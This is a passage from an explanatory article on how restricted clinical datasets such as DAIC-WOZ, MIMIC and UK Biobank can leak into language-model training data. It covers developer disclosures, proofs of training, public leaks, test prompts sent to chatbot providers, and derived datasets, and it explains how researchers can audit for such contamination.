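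Nobody outside OpenAI can run this kind of search for gpt-oss-120b. Sui and colleagues could not search the training data of closed models either, and treated them as unaudited comparisons to OLMo 2. One of these closed models, GPT-5-chat, had the highest score in their study, 59.7%, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on parts of the archive. A depression study could use the same design and report results for an open model whose training data has been searched alongside those for the closed one.

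### One group of patients under several names

If a developer has published a list of its training datasets, a researcher can search the list instead of the text. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *NS-Copilot* for nine models pretrained on recordings of brain activity. These aren't language models, but searching for a dataset by name raises the same problem for both. The team planned to test the models on three public datasets, including recordings of people with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and wanted to check whether any model had already trained on them.

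They searched by accession number, the catalogue number a repository gives each dataset, because several datasets can share a name. For example, the Parkinson's dataset is titled "Rest eyes open", which would describe many brain recordings.

Recordings from the same people can appear under several accession numbers. BrainOmni, one of the nine models, trained on a group of participants whose recordings the repository holds under nine numbers, and a search for one of them would miss the other eight. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for other releases of their own test data. They found one for the Alzheimer's group and three from the laboratory that had released the Parkinson's data. None of the four was in any model's training data.

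The audit worked because the two developers that had used this repository published full lists of accession numbers, 55 for a model called REVE and 24 for BrainOmni. One listed number differs from that of the Parkinson's dataset only in its last digit, so a careless reader could have mistaken it for a match. For most of the other models, the audit relied on the weaker evidence that their sources were different collections that do not redistribute this repository's recordings.

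Liu and colleagues also noticed that BrainOmni's developers had tested the model on data from 65 of the 88 people in the Alzheimer's dataset. The developers did not train the model on these data, but they could see the test results while making design choices. A search of the training data alone would not have revealed this.

Clinical language corpora also have several names. E-DAIC includes interviews from DAIC-WOZ, and some papers refer to it by the name of the AVEC 2019 competition. CognoMemory, the platform behind PROCESS-2, was previously called CognoSpeak. A search should include all of these names. Searching by name is most useful for post-training data, which developers often assemble from existing collections, and much less useful for a web crawl, because a transcript in a student's repository may not be labelled with any official name.

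### What developers disclose

Few developers of large language models publish anything like REVE's list. The three sentences about training data in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b name broad subjects, not datasets. Decontamination reports are more specific, but they cover only the test sets that the developer had and searched for. A developer's statement that it trained on a corpus is strong evidence of inclusion, but the lack of such a statement is hardly evidence either way.

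Godey and colleagues are unusually frank about the training data for their Gaperon models, which they released in several variants. For Pepper, they added the training portions of some benchmarks. For Garlic, they deliberately added the test sets to see how far this would raise the scores. Studies and disclosures need to name the exact variant, because readers can't tell from the family name alone whether a model was trained on the test sets.

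Two laws now require developers to disclose more. One, the EU's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty began in August 2025 for new models and applies to older models from August 2027. The European Commission's template asks providers to name large public datasets, describe smaller ones in general terms, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies can list fewer domains. The template also asks for the latest date of data collection, which could help rule out corpora created after that date.

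California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, the period of collection, at least a general range for the number of data points, and whether the data include personal information.

Neither law is likely to reveal one small corpus collected in a web crawl. An EU summary might list a code-hosting site among the main domains, but not the individual repositories on it. In California, a developer unaware of the transcripts could truthfully list public web pages as its source. Disclosing that the data include personal information would do little to identify the transcripts, because almost any large web crawl contains some. The laws are more likely to help when a developer has obtained a corpus directly from its holder, although a summary could still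 group it with other licensed data.

### Proofs of training data

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the developer. In a proof of training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the finished model. A commitment is a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer then proves that a stated training procedure turns the committed dataset into the committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for a method based on decision trees. It requires that an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, that anyone who produces one must know a dataset and model that fit the commitments and the procedure, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or model.

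A proof of this kind connects the model to a dataset but doesn't show whether a particular interview is in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system with a second step in which an auditor can request the result of a chosen function on the committed data. In principle, that function could count how often an interview transcript occurs. A count of zero would rule out the exact text, provided the committed dataset contained everything the model was trained on.

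That condition is hard to guarantee. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and excludes attacks in which the developer forges it. The paper describes this assumption as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. Someone would therefore have to authenticate the dataset by other means.

Computing time is another obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a 120-billion-parameter model could take about three hours, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Statistical methods that need less computation check whether the model's behaviour fits the declared data, but Liu and Sharma point out that a good fit does not rule out undeclared data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026),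 a newer scheme for language models, proves that a stated value, such as the model's error, is correct for particular text sequences, but it does not establish what other text the model trained on.

Witnesses, the record-keeping system by Liu and Sharma described earlier, comes closest to what a researcher needs. A verifier who has the final weights and the record, but not the training data, can check that test items were not included, even when an item is only a fragment of a batch, such as a single interview. So it is possible to prove that an exact text was left out, if the developer created the record during training.

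The guarantee holds only if the trainer cannot forge the record-keeping program, part of which runs on the trainer's own computers. The random re-runs are also weak against deliberate concealment of a small corpus. One update of a large model typically processes millions of tokens, enough to include all the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. If a developer managed to record false data for that update and the system re-ran 1% of updates, it would miss the deception 99% of the time. If the false data were spread over 500 updates, the chance of escaping detection would fall below 1%.

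This weakness matters less for accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem. An honest developer's record would contain the transcripts' fingerprints even if the developer didn't know the transcripts were there. But Witnesses dates from September 2026, which is too late for gpt-oss-120b.

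## Looking for public copies of a controlled-access corpus

OpenAI's disclosures don't establish whether gpt-oss-120b was trained on the E-DAIC interviews. A researcher can also investigate whether a copy was ever on the public web where a crawler could have fetched it.

### What an access gate stops

A crawler that visits the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Database* page gets a description of the interviews and a link to an application form. It can't get the transcripts there because access requires an application, but it could still collect them elsewhere if a student posted a copy in a public code repository.

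For the transcripts to enter training text through the web, someone must have posted a copy, a crawler must have fetched it while it was up, and the copy must have passed the developer's filters. As an invented example, if a crawler has a 60% chance of fetching any one public copy and a fetched copy has a 30% chance of passing the filters, a single public copy has an 18% chance of being included. With five copies, the crawler will almost certainly fetch at least one. If each copy passes or fails the filters independently, the chance that at least one is included rises to 63%. If all five are the same file and either all pass or all fail, the chance stays just under 30%, however many more copies appear.

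Filters probably remove tables more often than interview transcripts. A DAIC-WOZ transcript is plain English and averages around 800 words, well within the limits of 50 to 100,000 words that one developer reported. A table of PHQ-8 scores is mostly numbers, so a language or quality filter may well remove it.

Restricting access can also make contamination more likely, because developers cannot filter out a test set they do not hold. A decontamination filter would remove a 
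copy of a famous benchmark pasted on a public page, but it would keep an interview pasted from the restricted corpus. Each public copy of restricted material is therefore more likely to end up in training than a copy of the benchmark. There should be far fewer such copies, but the overall risk depends heavily on whether that is true.

### The UK Biobank exposures

The best-documented case is UK Biobank. It opened to researchers in 2012 and, until mid-2024, let them download de-identified data to their own computers by default. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), about 1,500 institutions had permission to do so. About 700 institutions whose agreements have ended have not confirmed deleting the data.

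Many of the known leaks began when scientific journals asked researchers to publish their analysis code and some uploaded data files along with it. UK Biobank's chief executive wrote in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that the organisation first found participant data in an online code repository in 2022, and found more as more journals encouraged researchers to share code.

Collins was replying to a Guardian investigation published in March 2026. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) reports that the newspaper found researchers had exposed data on dozens of occasions. One file contained millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. With a volunteer's help, a reporter identified that person's records from their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

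Collins answered that only a small proportion of researchers had made this mistake, that the files contained no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers, and that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, object that health records are often unique even without names, so someone who knows a few facts about a person may be able to find that person's record. This dispute matters a great deal for privacy but hardly affects the question of contamination, because the leaked files were the de-identified version of the corpus, which is the version researchers test models on.

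When UK Biobank cannot get a file removed any other way, it sends GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, by a privacy researcher who uses the online name Cynddl, counts 110 notices as of late April 2026, aimed at 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. The notices often name individual files but do not show what the files held. About a quarter were genetic files, and Cynddl writes only that the tables "could contain" health records.

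The true number of leaks is probably higher, because UK Biobank also gets researchers to remove files voluntarily, and those removals produce no notice. Cynddl thinks the notices go only to account holders whom UK Biobank cannot identify and who probably never had permission to hold the data. If so, at least some of these copies had already passed from an approved researcher to someone else. Copies of about 30 of the repositories were still online elsewhere in April.

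Even if each research group is unlikely to post a corpus publicly by mistake, a leak becomes likely when many groups hold it. If 300 groups each have a 1% chance of ever doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The 1% is invented, and the UK Biobank counts don't provide a real rate because nobody has published how many of the 170 developers were approved researchers.

In April 2026 an anonymous e-mailer told UK Biobank that participant data was for sale on a Chinese shopping site, and UK Biobank staff found three listings. By then most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's secure platform, which stopped them from downloading the original data files. They could still export their results, which were not checked for participant records. UK Biobank's committee believes the people involved modified participant tables and then exported them. In two of the three cases, an institution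 admitted that someone outside the approved project had used a registered researcher's account. The committee believes nobody bought the data, though it relied heavily on what the institutions told it.

These listings were a more serious breach than an accidental upload, but a less likely route into training text. The shopping site carries only advertisements, and sellers deliver the files by other means, so a crawler would have collected a description and perhaps a screenshot. A data file forgotten in a public repository is much easier to collect.

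An earlier incident shows that automated systems pick up such files. In 2020, UK Biobank learned that a file of feedback-form data, not research data, was open to anyone on the web. UK Biobank's *Report for the ICO*, written for the UK's data protection regulator, states that search engines had indexed the file and that third parties had opened it. UK Biobank could not establish how often third parties had opened the file or who they were because the web logs covered only the previous 14 days, and someone who leaks a research corpus will rarely have better logs.

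None of these accounts reports that UK Biobank data has turned up in the training data of a language model. The committee warns that a model trained on participant records might reproduce them when prompted, but it gives no example. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the data stayed out, because UK Biobank searches code and data sites for its files but does not describe any search of training corpora. The largest known file may also have been a poor candidate for inclusion, since a table with millions of diagnoses is far longer than some filters allow and does not read like English prose, but neither obstacle applies to interview transcripts.

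Takedown counts exist for UK Biobank because it searches for public copies every day and an outsider tracks its takedown notices. Its own monitoring still missed the sale listings. If a corpus that gets less attention has no known leaks, that may only mean that nobody has looked.

### Excerpts that the licence allows

Some public text from restricted corpora was published with permission. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* forbids users to pass on the E-DAIC database "or parts of it", but allows them to use the data for illustration in papers and presentations if they protect the participants' identities. The licence sets no maximum length for these excerpts.

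Researchers have published samples of DAIC-WOZ too. Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 100 randomly chosen DAIC-WOZ sessions. Their open-access article, *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, includes a figure with a sample from one session's transcript. A research aggregator also lists the figure separately, as *A sample of a transcript from one of the sessions*, with the corpus's name in the caption.

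Whether the words in that figure can reach a language model depends on the training pipeline. A pipeline that keeps only the article's text would keep the caption but lose the transcript inside the picture, while one that reads page images, as some do for PDF files, could keep both. Either would keep an excerpt printed as an ordinary quotation, and open-access biomedical papers are a standard part of training data.

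Published excerpts are likely to have only a small effect on a model's test score. An excerpt from one session can help the model with at most one of 100 test interviews, and probably only if the paper also gives that participant's score. The simplest remedy is to collect the excerpts, identify the sessions they came from, and leave those sessions out of the test. Many short quotations across many papers would be harder to trace, but a researcher who has the corpus can match them to sessions.

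Teferra and colleagues also call DAIC-WOZ "publicly available", presumably meaning that outsiders can get it, although researchers have to apply for access. A reader who relied on that phrase would conclude that contamination was almost certain, while one who relied on the application form might conclude that it was impossible. Checking the holder's own access page is safer than taking a corpus's status from a paper that used it.

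### Licensed news text that spread anyway

CoNLL-2003 shows what can happen to restricted text over a longer period. It tests named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. The English part consists of Reuters news articles. The official page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, offers only the annotations, for copyright reasons. Anyone who wants the articles has to get them from NIST, a US standards agency, which provides them free for research.

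*Time Travel in LLMs*, a 2023 study of contamination, points out that the dataset site Hugging Face hosted copies of CoNLL-2003 and another licensed corpus, OntoNotes, although their licences prohibit it. One Hugging Face page for CoNLL-2003 lists 14,041 training, 3,250 validation and 3,453 test examples, but also repeats the official notice that only the annotations are available.

In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first examples of the dataset. It produced the opening sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", with every label correct. It also generated parts of the validation and test sets, including annotation errors such as China labelled as a person. In a later paper, Sainz and colleagues also got the opening lines from two programming models, WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot. They were not surprised,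 since people had uploaded the dataset to GitHub several times and all three models had trained on GitHub.

The opening lines alone would be poor evidence. Tutorials and papers tend to illustrate a dataset with its first example, so a model can learn that example without training on the dataset. This seems to have happened in ROOTS, the training corpus of the BLOOM model. Sainz and colleagues searched it and found the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 with its annotations, but nothing else from the dataset. The annotation errors and the test examples are much more convincing, because a model that works out the labels itself is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

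Sainz and colleagues tried the same request with ACE05, a corpus for extracting information from text that researchers have to buy a licence to use. ChatGPT produced the right format and plausible document identifiers, but the example did not exist in the corpus, so there was no sign of the licensed text. They nevertheless took the format and identifiers to show that the model had seen the dataset, and classed such results as "suspicious" rather than clean.

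That reading seems too strong. Sainz and colleagues mention elsewhere that the ACE05 annotation guidelines are public, and a model could learn the format from those or from papers that describe the corpus. The depression interviews also have a manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *E-DAIC Depression Database*, that anyone can read without applying for access to the corpus. A model that can describe Ellie and how the sessions were run may have been trained on the manual but not on the interviews.

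The difference between the two corpora probably arose because more copies of CoNLL-2003 were public. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not count copies of ACE05, and a failed request does not show that ChatGPT had never trained on it. CoNLL-2003 is also an extreme case, because it is a very popular benchmark, had circulated for twenty years, and contains old news articles that most people feel are harmless to share. Researchers are more likely to handle clinical interviews with care, and the holder of the interviews has better reasons to track down copies. CoNLL-2003 therefore shows that a licence does not guarantee that text stays out of training data, but it does not show how likely a leak of DAIC-WOZ is.

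### Books behind a paywall

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, asked whether OpenAI's models recognise text that only paying customers should be able to read. They used 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which they had obtained legally. (Tim O'Reilly, one of the three, founded the company.)

Their test came from *DE-COP* (2024), a method for detecting copyrighted training text. Each multiple-choice question shows the model a passage and three paraphrases of it, and the model has to pick the original. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers then compared the model's results on books old enough to have been in the training data with its results on books that came out too late for that.

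GPT-4o did much better on the older books. Its AUROC for whole books was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not show strong recognition of the paywalled text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss advise caution because the sample is small and the confidence intervals are wide. Even if the books split evenly, each group would have only 17.

The more basic objection, and the usual weakness of membership inference, is that the two groups differ in more than their chance of being in the training data. Newer technical books discuss newer software, and a model may be worse at telling an original from a paraphrase when the subject is unfamiliar. The smaller model's failure counts slightly against this explanation, since new software should have been unfamiliar to it too. But that model may have been too weak at the task to show any difference.

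The result is still a reason not to rely on a paywall.

 

Even a sound positive result would not show how GPT-4o learned the passages. It could have learned them from pirated copies, a subscriber's upload or long quotations on other sites. Popular technical books also attract far more unauthorised copying than a few hundred clinical interviews, so the result is weak evidence of how often research corpora leak.

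### How to search for copies

UK Biobank's routine for finding public copies of its data is a useful model. According to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, its tools search GitHub, GitLab, Gitee, Hugging Face and Zenodo every day. When a repository looks suspicious, a fast scan first searches the full history of every file for patterns such as participant numbers, because a file deleted from the current version remains in earlier ones. An AI system then reads the project's description and examines the files to judge whether they contain real participant data, and people check the results.

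A researcher with one corpus and a few days can do something similar by hand.

| Where or what to search | What it can find | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| File names and column headings | Copies with the original file structure | Renamed files; analysis scripts that mention the same names |
| Distinctive phrases | Transcripts or notes under any name | Reworded text; files that search engines have not indexed |
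| Dataset hubs | Full copies and datasets derived from the corpus | Copies under unrelated names |
| Takedown archives | Copies that the holder has already reported | Files that people removed voluntarily |
| Forks and file histories | Copies that outlived the original | Private copies |
| Contamination registries | Cases that other researchers have reported | Everything nobody has reported |

File names are the best search terms to start with because they reveal nothing about participants, but they produce many false alarms. Almost any public script for analysing MIMIC contains the names of MIMIC's tables, so a match usually leads to code without data. Synthetic records can also be mistaken for real ones. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish synthetic records to label them clearly and to avoid identifiers that look like real ones, but not every project will do this.

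Searching for phrases needs more care, because a researcher should not type a participant's words into a public search engine. For DAIC-WOZ, the researcher can search for several of Ellie's questions in a row, which are distinctive of the corpus because she draws on a limited set, and which reveal nothing about a participant. This search will not find the original E-DAIC transcripts, which contain only the participant's side. For those, and for hospital notes, the researcher can search for phrases that published papers have already quoted, or ask the corpus holder to run the search.

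GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, after removing personal information and any URLs where it could not establish a violation. A notice gives the researcher a date by which a copy was public, but not the date it was uploaded. The repository may also have forks, which are copies that other users have made in their own accounts, so the researcher should check every matching repository for them.

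*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) is a good registry to check first, with 566 entries covering 91 contaminated sources. A clinical corpus's absence from such a list is very weak evidence that it is uncontaminated, because the field focuses on public benchmarks.

Before trusting an empty result, the researcher should test the search on text known to be public, such as an excerpt in an open-access paper. A search that cannot find the excerpt would probably miss a leaked transcript too. Even a good search mainly finds what is online today. If someone posted the corpus in 2022 and removed it in 2023, a crawler may have copied it in between, and that copy would remain after the removal. Common Crawl's public index can show whether and when it fetched a particular page. A developer may also have collected code repositories separately, so a missing entry does not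 rule out the file's presence in the training data.

The record of the search should include the date, the sites, the kinds of query and the number of matches that someone opened and checked. For each real copy, it should state how many records the copy contained, whether labels came with them, and when it was public. An invented entry might read:

We searched for public copies of the corpus on 3 December 2026 and found two. The first held 12 full transcripts without scores and was online from March 2023 to July 2024. The second held 107 PHQ-8 scores listed by participant number and was first uploaded in October 2025. We informed the corpus holder on the day of the search.

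For gpt-oss-120b, only the first copy matters, because OpenAI published the weights two months before the second copy appeared. The researcher could rerun the evaluation without those 12 interviews and see whether the result changes. The search would still have shown that the corpus can leak, which makes an undiscovered copy more plausible.

A researcher who finds a leak should write privately to the corpus holder, giving the address, the date and the kind of file. A public comment on the repository, or a link in a paper or registry, would draw attention to the leak. The researcher should not download the whole file to check it or paste rows into a chatbot, since either would create another copy. The holder can ask the uploader to remove the data and send a takedown notice if that fails. Public takedown notices can contain the original addresses and may lead readers to surviving copies, so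 the paper should report the number and kind of records without citing the notice.

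## Checking routes that do not pass through the public web

A developer can train on a controlled-access corpus even if nobody has posted it online. The developer can apply for access like any other researcher, collect records that people paste into a chatbot, or use a dataset that someone else made from the corpus. A search for public copies would miss most of these routes, so a researcher also has to check access terms, service settings and the origins of other datasets.

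### Developers that hold the data legitimately

Google has openly trained models on one of the MIMIC datasets. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), by Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes medical models built on Gemma 3, a general model with public weights. The training data include 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with the radiologists' written reports. The paper lists no hospital notes from MIMIC-III or its successor, MIMIC-IV. The text-only version of MedGemma probably wasn't trained on the X-ray reports either, because its training omitted the stages that taught the other version to read images.

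Whether a test on MIMIC-CXR is contaminated depends on which reports the tester uses. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version, Google tested only on data that it had held out of MedGemma's training. A researcher who drew reports at random from all of MIMIC-CXR would probably pick many that the model had trained on.

Even on held-out reports, MedGemma has an advantage over a model that has never trained on MIMIC-CXR, because it has learned how these radiologists write. For the report-writing test, Google used the version from before post-training, which followed the MIMIC-CXR style better. The test reports stayed out of training, so this advantage isn't contamination, but a comparison between models should mention it. MedGemma also improved on X-rays from other sources. On CheXpert, which was not in its training data, the smaller MedGemma scored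 48.1, compared with 32.6 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size.

Google also tested MedGemma on two tasks made from MIMIC-IV. AgentClinic-MIMIC-IV has 200 simulated consultations, and EHRNoteQA has 962 multiple-choice questions about discharge summaries. The team marks both as data that the model did not see at any stage of development.

That label is less certain than it looks. Every MedGemma model starts from Gemma 3, and the team concedes that it is hard to tell whether Gemma 3's large training mixture included the general benchmarks. It is just as hard to tell whether it included MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV also come from the same Boston hospital and share many patients, so a discharge summary in MIMIC-IV may repeat sentences from an X-ray report in MIMIC-CXR. A tester could match patient numbers across the two datasets and exclude anyone whose X-ray reports were in the training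 portion of MIMIC-CXR.

The scores give no sign that Google's medical training included the EHRNoteQA answers. MedGemma 1.5 got 80.4% of the questions right and Gemma 3 got 78.0%, a difference of about 23 questions. On EHRQA, a different set of questions about artificial records, the small MedGemma model's score rose from 67.6% to 89.6% between versions, after Google added EHRQA's training portion. Its EHRNoteQA score rose by only one point in the same update. Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 can't detect anything that Gemma 3 had already learned.

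Other medical models have trained on MIMIC-CXR. Google fine-tuned its earlier Med-Gemini models on 237,912 of the images, according to *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024). *Interpretable Bilingual Multimodal Large Language Model for Diverse Biomedical Tasks* (2024) describes a model trained on 354,569 MIMIC-CXR cases along with many other datasets. Each MIMIC dataset is worth checking separately for any medical model, because "trained on MIMIC" could refer to X-ray reports, hospital notes or both.

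The depression interviews have stricter terms than MIMIC. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, offers the data to "qualified requestors" for research and education, and company employees can qualify. Companies cannot get DAIC-WOZ at all, and the USC Institute for Creative Technologies forbids any commercial use of E-DAIC. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully have used these interviews as Google used MIMIC-CXR, which supports Ishikawa and Duke's judgement that lawful exact inclusion is less plausible for E-DAIC.

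A university group could still train a model on the interviews for non-commercial research. The E-DAIC licence's ban on redistributing the data does not mention models, so it is unclear whether the group could publish the weights.

### When a test prompt becomes training data

Researchers can also hand a corpus to a developer by testing the developer's model on it. Suppose someone pastes a DAIC-WOZ interview into a chatbot and asks for a PHQ-8 score. The interview could then reach a training set in four steps:

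1. The provider receives the text on its servers and keeps it after the model has replied.
2. Staff may read some of the stored conversations, for example to look for abuse.
3. If the terms and the account settings allow it, the provider adds the conversation to a pool of possible training data. Some services do this by default unless the user opts out.
4. The provider picks conversations from the pool and trains a later model on them.

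The model that answered the prompt cannot have learned from it beforehand, but the next version could learn from it, and researchers often repeat an old test when a new version comes out.

Opting out of one step doesn't necessarily stop the others.

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Training on the conversation | The provider stores the text, and staff may read it |
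| Human-review opt-out | Staff reading the text | The provider stores the text and may train on it |
| Zero retention | Storage after the reply | Logs or caches may keep copies, depending on how the provider defines the term |
| Model on the lab's own computer | The text reaching a provider | Someone in the lab leaks the data |

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, counted how much test data researchers had exposed in this way during ChatGPT's first year. They found 212 relevant papers, dated between late November 2022 and early October 2023, that had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on users' content. These researchers exposed 4,714,753 samples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets were exposed almost completely.

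"Exposed" here means that OpenAI could have trained on the samples, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The count could be too high because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. They also assumed that nobody had opted out, because they found no evidence of it. The count could also be too low because they could not include unpublished experiments and left out data sent through OpenAI's API, the interface for programs. OpenAI's policy allowed training on API data too until March 2023.

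Balloccu and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT, after an update, did better on benchmarks that researchers had already shown it. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the prompts, because an updated model might well have improved anyway.

Test prompts could be more harmful than a copy on a web page. A prompt includes the task instructions and sometimes the correct answer, because the researcher provides solved examples or asks the model to grade an answer. Test items that researchers have shortened or reworded would also be harder for developers to filter out. Balloccu and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a benchmark is safe if only authorised people can access it, because those people may themselves send it to the provider.

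These figures are for 2023 and are weak evidence about today's services. For a later test, the relevant policy and account settings are those in force on the day someone sent the data.

PhysioNet's advice has become stricter. Its MIMIC-IV user agreement forbids sharing access with anyone else, and PhysioNet applies this to online services. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives. On Azure, researchers had to opt out of human review. The page is dated April 2023 but mentions Gemini, which Google released that December, so PhysioNet probably edited it later.

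PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) requires that outside services keep no MIMIC data, and tells researchers to verify that the provider does not train on the data or let staff read it. It endorses no service, and warns that even one advertising "zero data retention" may keep text in logs or caches, and that policies can change without notice. PhysioNet says researchers should not use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify. Taken literally, this excludes almost every commercial service, because customers cannot inspect the provider's servers. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally instead.

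*Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) shows what these rules mean in practice. It compares how well 21 models diagnose patients, using 1,000 MIMIC-IV hospital admissions. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for the London company Rhazes AI, cite PhysioNet's earlier guidance. They ran most of the tests on Azure, Vertex AI and Anthropic's service, all of which PhysioNet had suggested.

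They also used two services that PhysioNet had not suggested. They judged Cohere's API safe because the company complied with US health privacy law and did not train on data once a user had opted out. But they report that Cohere stores the data on Google Cloud, so this use would not meet the zero-retention rule PhysioNet published four weeks after their paper came out.

The other was OpenAI's own API. Sarvari and Al-fagih state that they first made sure no data was shared with OpenAI. They presumably mean that they turned off a data-sharing setting, since OpenAI's servers had to receive the text to process it. Two of the models on this API acted as judges. For each true diagnosis, a judge decided whether the patient's data supported it and whether the tested model had found it, so the judge's prompts must have included the correct diagnoses as well as the record. If a provider ever trained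 on such prompts, that would be inclusion with labels, the more serious kind.

Nothing suggests that any of these companies trained on the records. But anyone who tests one of their later models on MIMIC-IV should still list the study as a possible exposure. If the two researchers can provide the list of admissions, the tester can leave those admissions out.

The MedGemma team faced similar choices. For privacy reasons, it did not test OpenAI's o3 on MIMIC-CXR. But in the AgentClinic consultations it used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to play the patient, so GPT-4o's prompts must have contained details of cases derived from MIMIC-IV.

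A lab can check its own prompts but not those of every other group with the same corpus. For example, someone planning to test a newer model on the DAIC-WOZ sessions that Teferra and colleagues used could ask them which services they sent the transcripts to and with what settings. A lab can avoid sending transcripts to an outside service by running a model with public weights, such as gpt-oss-120b, on its own computers.

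### Restricted data inside other datasets

A corpus can also reach a developer inside a dataset with a different name. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on 39,968 examples from Chest ImaGenome, which the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes only as a chest X-ray dataset from IBM Research. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, but a search of the training list for "MIMIC" would not find this dataset.

Some derived datasets also contain edited text. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024), a survey, mentions MIMIC-PRO, a version of MIMIC-CXR with references to time removed from the reports. Removing them helps stop models from inventing comparisons with earlier scans, but it can also break up the runs of words that an exact search relies on.

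Other datasets contain the records in the form of questions and answers. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes four training tasks that Google made from MIMIC-CXR: telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, identifying the abnormality, answering synthetic questions, and writing the report. A model could learn a patient's findings from the first three without being trained on a full sentence of the report.

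Synthetic data is harder to trace. Suppose a lab gives a language model a real interview and asks for a similar one about a different person. The invented line about sleeping badly since a brother moved out might become:

> my sister left in march and now i'm up on the sofa all night

The lab keeps the original PHQ-8 score of 14, makes a few hundred such interviews and publishes them as synthetic training data. A developer who downloads them has no reason to suspect a connection with DAIC-WOZ, and a search for the participant's words finds nothing. The only way to discover the connection is to ask the lab which records it started from.

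Google made some of MedGemma's training data in a similar way, but from medical question sets. It collected about 200,000 new questions by showing a large model five existing ones at a time and asking for another. The EHRQA questions are also synthetic, but their records come from Synthea, a program that simulates patients, so those records don't reproduce any real patient's record. "Synthetic" in a data list could mean either method.

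A model can also pick up information from another model. Google trained MedGemma partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher". The MedGemma data list covers the material used for distillation, but not the teacher's earlier training data. Sainz and colleagues raise the same concern about open models that learn from the output of a closed model that shows clear signs of contamination.

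### When the model itself is restricted

If a model can pass on what it learned from a corpus, the corpus holder has a reason to restrict the model as well as the data. PhysioNet does this for some models, including the seven language models that Lehman, Jain and colleagues released with *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021). Downloading them requires the same kind of credentials, signed agreement and training course as downloading the notes.

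Lehman and colleagues wanted to know whether a hospital could safely publish a model trained on notes that still contained names. They inserted invented names into the MIMIC-III notes, trained models on them, and tried to recover which conditions each named patient had. Simple methods revealed nothing meaningful, but the researchers warn that better methods might. They also mention earlier ClinicalBERT models that other researchers had released publicly, so not every clinical model is access-controlled.

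The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has gone further for human genomic data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including the model's parameters, as a derivative of that data. An approved user who trains such a model may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project ends. Entering the data into a public AI tool also breaks the terms.

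NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains that the restrictions exist because a model may memorise its training data and later leak it. Strangers could then use a model on a public website to obtain data that the access procedure was meant to protect. NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked researchers for ways to share models safely.

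A rule like this would also make contamination less likely if users obeyed it, because other developers could not train on the restricted model's output. But if it had covered MIMIC-CXR, Google could not have released MedGemma, which anyone can now download and use to write X-ray reports. Those reports could end up in other models' training data, although they would cause contamination only if they carried over something from the original records.

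The NIH rule does not cover depression interviews or hospital notes. In December, NIH (2025) proposed requiring controlled access for more kinds of data from research it supports, including personal health data. Under the proposal, a repository that only requires users to register would not count as controlled-access.

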